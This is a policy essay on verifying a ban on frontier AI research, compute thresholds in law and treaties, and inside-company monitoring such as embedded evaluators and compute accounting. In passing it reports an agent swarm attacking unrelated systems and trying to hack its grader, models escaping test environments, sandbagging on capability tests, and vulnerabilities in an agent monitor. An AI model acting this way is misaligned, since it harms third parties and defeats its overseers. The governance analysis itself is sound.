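The five mechanisms in the third group check how declared chips are used. The most valuable for monitoring research is a review of training code for new methods. A secret project might discover a technique on a small hidden cluster and then want to exploit it on a large monitored one. Inspectors at the large cluster would look for any relevant technique that was not already public. The draft treaty has a version of this, requiring all monitored training runs to keep to a list of approved techniques. Another mechanism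 is to scan finished models' inputs and outputs for signs of banned research. But users can disguise their requests, and a scan of declared chips will miss models running anywhere else.

The last group has only three mechanisms, all meant to keep dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading. Scher suggests preventing anyone from training a model that can do AI research, for example by capping code at 5% of its training data and requiring a low score on tests of research skill. Nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do, however. If such models already exist, states could try to stop their weights from spreading, but company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced government. States could also keep new algorithms and training data secret, but an important algorithm is often small enough for one person to carry away in their head.

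### Secret data centres and automated research

The most important of Scher's three conclusions from the catalogue is that secret data centres are the hardest problem. A covert project could use them to test ideas out of inspectors' sight and to run AI models that do research. Most of the methods above fail there because code review, auditors and scans of chip use all need the cooperation of an organisation the authority already knows about.

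He also concludes that a few mechanisms are much more useful than the others. Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find covert projects, and automated reviews the best way to monitor declared ones, with people stepping in only when a program finds something. Third, he concludes that the mechanisms differ greatly in how soon a government could use them. Interviews, informant schemes and signed statements of compliance could start quickly, but much of the chip monitoring still needs years of development, or at least much more research. He warns that some of the methods would be dangerous in the hands of a repressive government.

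Scher is still unsure whether these measures together would be good enough. In his talk a year earlier, he called verification of the research ban one of the "weak points in our current plan". The longer catalogue clarifies what governments could try, but it includes no method that would reliably find a small secret laboratory.

A legal ban might greatly reduce frontier research even without good detection, because most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law, and investors would leave the field. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to about 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate seems plausible for companies, which depend on customers and investors. It is less reassuring for a state project, whose staff would face no prosecution at home and might be rewarded for their work.

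Monitoring is easier while people do the research. A covert project now needs both experts and compute, and the experts are few enough to keep track of. If AI systems can do the work, a covert project will need compute but not experts. The estimates of 5,000 or 70,000 people would then be a poor measure of how many researchers there are, because anyone with the weights of a capable model and some chips could run many copies of it.

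Automated AI research need not take a large building full of chips. Barnett says that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on a cluster of only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, roughly the capacity of an ordinary portable drive, and a state that had deleted its copies could hardly prove it. Inspectors would have to look for people running such models to do AI research, instead of interviewing a known group of specialists. One advantage of automation is that reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer moral and legal objections than reading a scientist's messages.

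In June 2026 Scher wrote that AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. If so, the interviews and employment checks in Article IX would be much less valuable than they would have been when he and his co-authors drafted it.

### Five researchers and eight chips

Suppose five researchers at a university have a cluster of eight H100 chips. They have an idea for a new way to adjust a model's weights during training, which they hope will halve the compute needed to train a language model. They plan to test it with a one-week run.

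The treaty's rules on chips and training do not apply to them. Their cluster of eight H100s is half the size at which chips must move to a monitored facility, a limit that MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A week of training on it uses about half the compute at which a training run needs approval. If they were using known methods to train a model that finds tumours in scans, they could continue.

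Article VIII has no minimum size, however, and the researchers are studying how to train general-purpose AI. Whether they may continue depends on whether halving the compute counts as reducing it "dramatically", and the draft gives no number. They can ask the Research Controls division, which has to answer questions about what is banned. If it classes the work as banned, the project has to end, and the university may not host it, the professor may not supervise it, and a student may not write it up for a journal.

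If the work is controlled, it can go ahead under supervision. The treaty leaves the details open, but a regime that used the main mechanisms in Scher's catalogue would start with registration. The team would describe the method, the models and data they mean to use, and the result they expect. A reviewer would then have to judge how large the saving might be before the experiment has measured it.

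During the project, an automated reviewer reads the five researchers' code and experiment logs. In the third week, a student might combine the new method with an idea that was not in the plan and find that the two work much better together. The reviewer would then report a new training algorithm, and inspectors might ask to see more. They might interview all five researchers and compare their accounts with the logs. If one of the researchers later leaves for a start-up, the authorities may want to know what the start-up does.

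Before publishing, the team submits its paper and code. If the combined method only halves the compute, the authority might let the paper appear. If it cuts the compute tenfold, the researchers have made the kind of discovery for which Article IX requires a secure reporting channel, even though their original plan was lawful. They would have to report it, and the division could classify further work on it as banned. They could not then publish the result or teach it to their students, though they would still know how it works.

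A comprehensive regime would apply all this even to a team of five, because small teams have produced many of the methods behind large models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined 36 pre-training innovations used to develop Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The inventors of the transformer trained all the models in their original paper on one machine with eight older chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's. These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which matter because an idea that works on a small model often fails on a large one. They therefore understate the computing power the whole process took.

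The five could also tell nobody. Scher considers a cluster of this size effectively undetectable, and a challenge inspection would require somebody to suspect them first. One of the five might report the others, or they might give themselves away by publishing. They would also risk being discovered if they tested the method on a large model, because they would need many more chips, and the inspectors at a monitored data centre would ask where the new algorithm had come from.

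## The case for monitoring only above a threshold

Supporters of thresholds think that supervising a project as small as the five researchers' would waste an authority's time. They want it to concentrate on the few projects large enough to produce a model with new and dangerous abilities, and to leave everyone else under ordinary law. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) was the first full defence of the idea, which has unusually broad support. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, industry and government have mostly agreed that the law should treat the most advanced systems as a separate category.

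### Few, expensive and hard to hide

Most work on AI has little to do with large-scale danger. A program that reads X-rays or forecasts a shop's sales may make mistakes, but it will not help anyone build a biological weapon. Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is an easy way to set such work aside and pick out the few general-purpose models that might cause large-scale harm for closer scrutiny.

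Few organisations can afford a frontier training run, so regulators would have few to watch. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks they could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, which do such runs only once or twice a year and take months over each. He calculates that if past growth continued, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030. It would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses, so the building would be hard to hide. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that a rule aimed at models costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars would also automatically exempt small developers.

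The number of large models is growing quickly, though. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and thought there might be several more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 30, including six released within two months. A regulator could still keep track of 30 models, but a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP will cover more and more models no longer near the frontier.

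Developers already estimate a training run's compute in advance to budget for chips, so a law can require precautions before training starts, such as better protection against theft of the weights. The data centre's owner can check roughly how much compute the run used without seeing the developer's code or data.

A published numerical threshold also limits officials' discretion. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Companies cannot plan for unspecified criteria, and a court would struggle to judge whether officials had applied them fairly.

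The weakest part of the case is the link between compute and danger. More compute usually reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean greater ability, and greater ability can mean more risk, but there are exceptions at each step. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and sensibly conclude that it should trigger only duties that are fairly cheap and easy to undo, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The test results can then show whether the developer has to do anything more expensive. They add that, other things being equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold.

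All of this assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous training runs. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less useful if they didn't. Caputo (2025) already saw increasing evidence that developers were moving away from ever larger pre-training runs, a shift with serious consequences for rules that depend on such runs.

### Measuring compute, capability or the company

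Thresholds can use measures other than compute. Bommasani and colleagues describe four kinds, based on the developer, the cost of the model, the model's properties and its impact on the public. They recommend starting from the purpose of the rule. A government that wants to protect start-ups might exempt companies with few employees, and one that fears cyberattacks might test models for hacking skill. Governments should then ask when the figure can be known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. Without outside verification, companies may decide for themselves that a law does not apply to them, which Bommasani and colleagues give as the reason an earlier AI rule in New York had little effect.

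Impact thresholds, such as a minimum number of users, are of little use for monitoring research because nobody knows a model's impact until after its release. The serious candidates are thresholds based on compute, capability or the company itself.

A law that sets a compute threshold has to say which operations count toward a model's total. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists some of the difficulties. Developers generate artificial training data with other models, and a rule might or might not include that work. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so some operations happen twice. If a covered model discovers a better design, a new model built to that design might need too little compute to be covered. Two American states could answer these questions differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered.

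Heim and Koessler would avoid some of this trouble by counting only pre-training compute. They reasoned in 2024 that fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much compute and that developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep measuring. This shortcut was reasonable then but has become harder to defend. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that post-training took 10–20% of a model's training compute, and many observers expected the share to rise.

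**A capability threshold** comes closer to what governments worry about. It would exempt a huge but harmless model and cover a small dangerous one. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised this point in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that based its threshold on training compute and cost. In his veto message, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, he asked whether the state should instead evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

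A capability threshold depends on tests, and developers can test a model only during or after training, when it may already be dangerous or worth stealing. Tests are also easier to manipulate than a count of operations. A developer can choose easy tests or train the model to do badly on them, and even an honest tester cannot prove that an ability is absent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of. If capability were the only trigger, a small laboratory would have to test every model to find out whether the law applied.

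Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried about incentives. If discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look. This is a good argument against using capability to decide who is covered. It has less force once another threshold already covers the company and the law requires it to run the tests. Heim and Koessler suggest this order, with compute as the first filter and capability tests afterwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also use broad tests to keep the compute threshold up to date. When a new model reached a given score with less compute than its predecessors, a panel of experts would lower the threshold.

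**An entity-based threshold** selects companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute alone in 2024, so it would easily qualify, while a start-up with a budget of $50 million would be exempt. A company knows its budget in advance, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

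Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that many risks do not come from any single model. A company could let a foreign government steal a powerful training algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its safety systems. It could also combine two models that are fairly harmless separately, such as a skilled autonomous agent and a weaker model that knows dangerous biology. Rules about individual models would not cover any of these risks. They compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates drugs one at a time because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory, but it regulates banks largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

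Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. A covered developer could regularly report any major new abilities it had found, whichever model they appeared in. This approach would reach much further into research than a compute threshold does. Ball's earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says that regulating firms could cover every model a firm develops, including those for internal use, as well as its research practices.

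A company might try to escape monitoring by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers the split would be obvious. That seems right. They have more difficulty with the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to companies well below the threshold. They think the leading firms would still need special rules, but say they "do not have any very good answer" for the rest.

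Bommasani and colleagues had reached a more sceptical conclusion a few weeks earlier. They warned against general company-level thresholds because small firms can build very influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, while a headcount or revenue rule may catch large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold largely avoids catching those large companies because it counts only spending on AI research, but it would still miss an efficient small developer. Bommasani and colleagues don't regard compute as sufficient either, and think it works best as a first screen that takes little effort to apply.

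A threshold can also move with the field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art, and recommends more demanding audits for the companies closest to it. Nobody would have to keep updating a number, but a developer near the cutoff might not know whether it was covered until a competitor released something better.

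### Thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly chosen compute, and American states have added revenue to spare smaller companies.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom or what it selects | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Issued in October 2023; no longer in force | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | Notice of training; reports on security and safety tests |
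| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models in application since August 2025 | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with some flexibility | Notice to the European Commission; evaluations, risk reduction, security, incident reports |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Published reports and incident reports; for large developers, a safety framework and risk summaries |
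| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to New York's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These five laws require reports, tests and audits. Probably the most intrusive power in them is the European Commission's power to demand access to a covered model, including its source code, to evaluate it. But none of the laws sets up surveillance of research, with officials routinely reading researchers' code, interviewing them about their ideas or approving their experiments.

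When President Biden signed his order, it covered only future models, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ operations. The order required companies to report the results of any safety tests they ran, but it did not require them to run any. Heim and Koessler thought the reporting requirement still put strong pressure on companies to test. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

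Under the EU Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its provider can try to show that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, considering factors such as its training data and number of users, and it can change the threshold. Article 2 exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and generally exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. A provider must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The Commission should therefore hear about a company's largest commercial training runs, but not normally about the experiments that led to them.

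California's law has two tiers, set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, must publish a basic report when releasing it. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

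These large developers must also send the state summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This is the closest the law comes to monitoring research, since it covers models that the public may never see. But the company makes the assessment itself, and the state receives only a summary. A state department must also review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does, much as Bommasani and colleagues advised.

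MultiState (2025), which follows state legislation, called SB 53 "a small step" that policymakers could build on. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the news site The Paypers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required audits, but only from 2030, to give a very young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final law left them out.

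Publication and audits can show whether a company follows its own plan, but the plan may be poor. ARI complains that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. The complaint about the law is fair to the American statutes, but the EU Act does oblige providers to reduce systemic risks. Heim and Koessler's reasoning partly supports the lighter approach, because a crude threshold is a poor basis for heavy duties. But it does not justify stopping at disclosure once a company's own tests have found something dangerous.

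### Thresholds in draft treaties

The draft treaties use compute thresholds to impose much harsher rules. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture wrote in 2023, would ban developing, possessing or using AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figure, would have had to be switched off. Anyone developing or using a system between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards, which might include risk assessments and outside audits.

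States would declare their large concentrations of advanced chips and meet at least once a year to review the limit. The draft expects them to lower it as algorithms improve. An international agency could later lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, has the same upper limit and a slightly higher lower one. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, smaller runs need neither, and larger ones are banned. Unlike the 2023 treaty, it exempts existing models, but developers could not train many of them again. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, both several times the upper limit.

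Some arithmetic shows how these limits fit with the sixteen H100-equivalents that the draft allows outside monitored sites. At full speed an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that. Sixteen of them then perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At this rate, sixteen H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, or about five years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, a week and two years, because they assume each chip does more useful work. Sixteen H100s could match those times by using 8-bit numbers and running at about half their top speed for that format.

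The same calculation shows the rough scale of every threshold so far. The costs are based on an H100 rental price of $1.80 an hour, which Heim and Koessler used in 2024 and considered optimistic.

| Training compute | Use as a threshold | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Safeguards in the 2023 treaty | 2 days | 1 | $1,250 |
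| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring in MIRI's draft | 18 days | 3 | $12,500 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban in both treaties | 5 years | 290 | $1.25 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Systemic-risk duties in the EU | 50 years | 2,900 | $12.5 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Reporting duties in California | 500 years | 29,000 | $125 million |

The 2023 treaty sets its limits in 32-bit operations, but developers now mostly train models using numbers with fewer bits, so applying the limits would require a conversion rule.

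MIRI's limit on chips is mainly effective at the upper threshold, above which training is forbidden. Someone with the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would need five years to reach it, by which time the project would probably be out of date or discovered. But a group could pass the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in under three weeks on unmonitored chips, and the authority would mostly have to rely on the group to ask for approval.

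The treaties would ban training starting at a tenth of the compute at which EU law presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold. A run of that size costs little more than a million dollars, which many start-ups and some universities can afford. Banning such runs is hard to reconcile with Heim and Koessler's advice on crude measures. Scher and colleagues answer, as they do elsewhere, that it is better to set the threshold too low than too high.

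Whether this argument is convincing depends mostly on how likely one thinks extinction is. Someone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger can reasonably want a large safety margin. Anyone else has reason to object that the draft forbids a great many training runs that would probably produce weaker models than the best ones already available to download.

### The five researchers again

The university team uses about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP when it runs eight H100s for a week at 40% of full speed. That is one five-thousandth of the EU's threshold and one fifty-thousandth of California's. The team would need about a century to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on its own cluster.

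None of the frontier duties in the five laws would apply. The researchers would not have to register the project, let a program read their code, give interviews or submit their paper before publication. They also would not have to write a safety framework or report incidents. In Europe, the research exemption would probably cover them even if they had far more chips.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would spare them too, since their cluster costs roughly $250,000 and the trigger is $1 billion in annual spending. But if a leading company hired all five and they ran the same experiment on the same number of chips, the company might have to include it in its reports to the government. A small test model would almost certainly fall below a capability threshold, although the team might have to test the model to prove that.

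The 2023 treaty contains no general restriction on research into better algorithms, but the team would cross its lower threshold on the fourth day. The researchers would then have to show that they were following the safeguards their government had chosen. For a group this small, a risk assessment and an outside audit could easily cost more than the experiment.

Under the limits on chips and training in MIRI's treaty, the team could run all eight chips for 36 days before needing approval. Without its separate articles on research, the treaty would therefore leave the researchers completely free.

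It would also remove the duty to report an accidental breakthrough, so the five could publish a tenfold saving the next morning. A regulator might learn of it from the journal, or only later, when someone's new model performed much better than expected for its compute. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms will weaken any fixed threshold, but expect this to happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust the limit.

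## Monitoring a few leading companies from the inside

With a compute threshold, a regulator learns that a company has trained a large model, but learns little about the experiments behind it or how the company uses its unreleased models. In autumn 2026, another approach gained support. Its proponents would monitor only the handful of companies at the frontier, not universities or start-ups, but would let outsiders see far more of what those companies do.

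Many of them also want to slow the companies down. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A week later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested ways for the United States to start pacing by itself. They define pacing as controlling when developers in one country, or in the whole world, build AI above a stated level of capability. They argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This holds only while Chinese companies are behind, because a rival that had caught up and was making its own discoveries would lose much less from an American slowdown.

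### Amodei's two essays

The best-known version of this approach comes from Dario Amodei, whose own company it would cover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its own successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over computers across the entire internet.

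Both worries concern events inside companies, and a report written when a model is released may come too late. Amodei thinks slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the training process as well as the finished model. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.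 Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But those supervisors work for a public authority and are backed by law, while evaluators in his voluntary version can see only what the company agrees to show them.

In November Amodei outlined legislation that would partly close this gap. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block training that was too risky. As a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, a company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as adding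 that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

Anthropic has adopted a much weaker speed limit. It will wait 14 days, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

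Amodei wants evaluators at "each frontier AI company". If Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate is right, that means five to ten firms in the United States. A law would still have to define the group. A threshold based on research spending would work better than one based on training compute, because the evaluators would be watching a whole company. These proposals go well beyond the state laws in force, which mostly require companies to publish their safety practices. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, had supported those laws but called transparency alone "no longer sufficient".

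### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

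1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it behaves, during training as well as after deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
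4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The concern about break-ins was topical. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

The first layer matters for monitoring research because it applies during training, before there is a product. The third resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, and he cites the accord as support for them. But an auditor can assess a company's controls on occasional visits, without the continuous access he has in mind. The reports also go to the company's board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to show them to a regulator or the public.

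The accord also has no means of enforcement. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows that laws might eventually follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a separate objection, disputing that an industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Even someone who trusts all six companies would have trouble checking whether they had kept their commitments.

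### Accounting for every chip

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that pacing was popular but nobody knew what it would mean in practice. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers a suggestion to set limits by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Dean and Larsen (2026) give a more detailed plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would publish audited accounts of how it uses its chips, and then move much of that compute away from making models more capable.

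Their argument for the accounts applies to almost any slowdown. A rule that slows AI development has to reduce something that goes into it, such as compute or labour, or require precautions that make the work less efficient. A company could follow such a rule on some of its chips and ignore it on the rest, so confirming compliance requires knowing how it uses all of them.

The company first logs every job. Each entry in its database gives the type of chip, the number of hours used, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry also includes the code and data, and links to any AI agent that started the job or was started by it. For a customer's request, it includes the model, the amount of text and whether the company will use the exchange in training. The company also keeps the transcript, unless it has agreed with the customer to store no data.

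Next, the company converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI programs sort some of the jobs and people sort the rest. "Capabilities" work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, the training of stronger models, and any internal use of AI that supports this work. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle in chips that are broken, newly delivered or held in reserve.

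The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its method, estimates its own error and describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work. Larger projects are more likely to be in the sample. The disclosure could start as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. Dean and Larsen want to move it quickly to a document that carries real legal liability, such as the company's financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to protect themselves.

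Finally, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an imaginary company, before and after it slows down:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Answers to customers that later feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
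| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows both count as capabilities work, so capabilities work falls from 66% to 20%. The example gives research a larger share than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025, which was about half.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company under commercial pressure might describe capabilities work as something else or leave some of its compute out of the accounts, and executives could lie. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. This figure is an estimate, not a trial result, and an error of that size matters more when the limit is low. They discuss a cap of 15% on capabilities work. If the 6% refers to total compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, two-fifths more than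 the rules allow. It would still be using far less than the 66% in the example.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to set up something more durable, such as an international plan of their own or MIRI's. They would use close monitoring of a few companies as a step towards a wider regime, whereas Amodei hopes such monitoring will make a halt unnecessary. Dean and Larsen say they published in a hurry and are not very confident in any one detail.

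Compute accounts would cover much more research than a training threshold does. If the five researchers from the earlier example worked at a leading company, their one-week test on eight H100s would appear in the database, along with its code. The test would use 1,344 chip-hours, while a company with as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do more than 200,000 times as much work in the same week. The test would therefore make no visible difference to the published shares, even if it led to a method that cut training compute tenfold and let each hour of capabilities work achieve much more. An auditor who read the code might notice the discovery, but the public could not detect it from the shares.

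### Deciding what counts as capabilities work

The accounts are useful only if companies and auditors sort jobs in the same way. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work and that many cases are borderline. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to supply a definition that meets three conditions. Cutting the compute spent on these activities should substantially slow AI progress. It should still do so if companies relabel or rearrange their work to avoid the limit. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on whether a given activity counts.

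Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies spend the rest of their compute on safety and keep serving customers. Serving customers spreads the power of AI more widely and helps outsiders learn what the models can do. If exempt work proved too hard to distinguish from the rest, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

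They do not expect to classify every activity correctly, and they prefer false positives to false negatives. A false positive counts harmless work as capabilities work, which uses up part of the company's allowance. A false negative exempts work that does speed up AI. A company that found such a gap could move a lot of compute into it and keep advancing while appearing to obey the limit. They also treat small jobs as negligible, which is reasonable for a limit on total compute but would not help an authority looking for a single important idea.

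This preference for a strict definition could discourage some of the safety research that the slowdown is supposed to make time for. Suppose a team finds a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably. That makes the model safer, but also more useful, so under Dean and Larsen's rule the project counts as capabilities work. With a cap of 15%, it would have to compete for chips with the company's main commercial research and might well not get them. But a loose definition would be easier to evade, so the strict one seems the better choice for a first attempt. The authority could add exemptions later, once auditors had seen how companies behave.

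### What companies have shown so far

Anthropic began publishing some of this information in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). It also said it would bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor these measurements, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

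Figures like these could give early warning that AI was taking over the research, which counting training operations would not reveal. But the company chose the measurements and took them itself. The word "leads" also leaves a lot of room for judgement, so another company could reach a very different percentage for similar work.

Outsiders have already looked inside more than one company. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks with Redwood Research probing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and they found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

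The fullest example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The work began a month before Amodei announced his plan and was temporary, whereas he describes a permanent presence.

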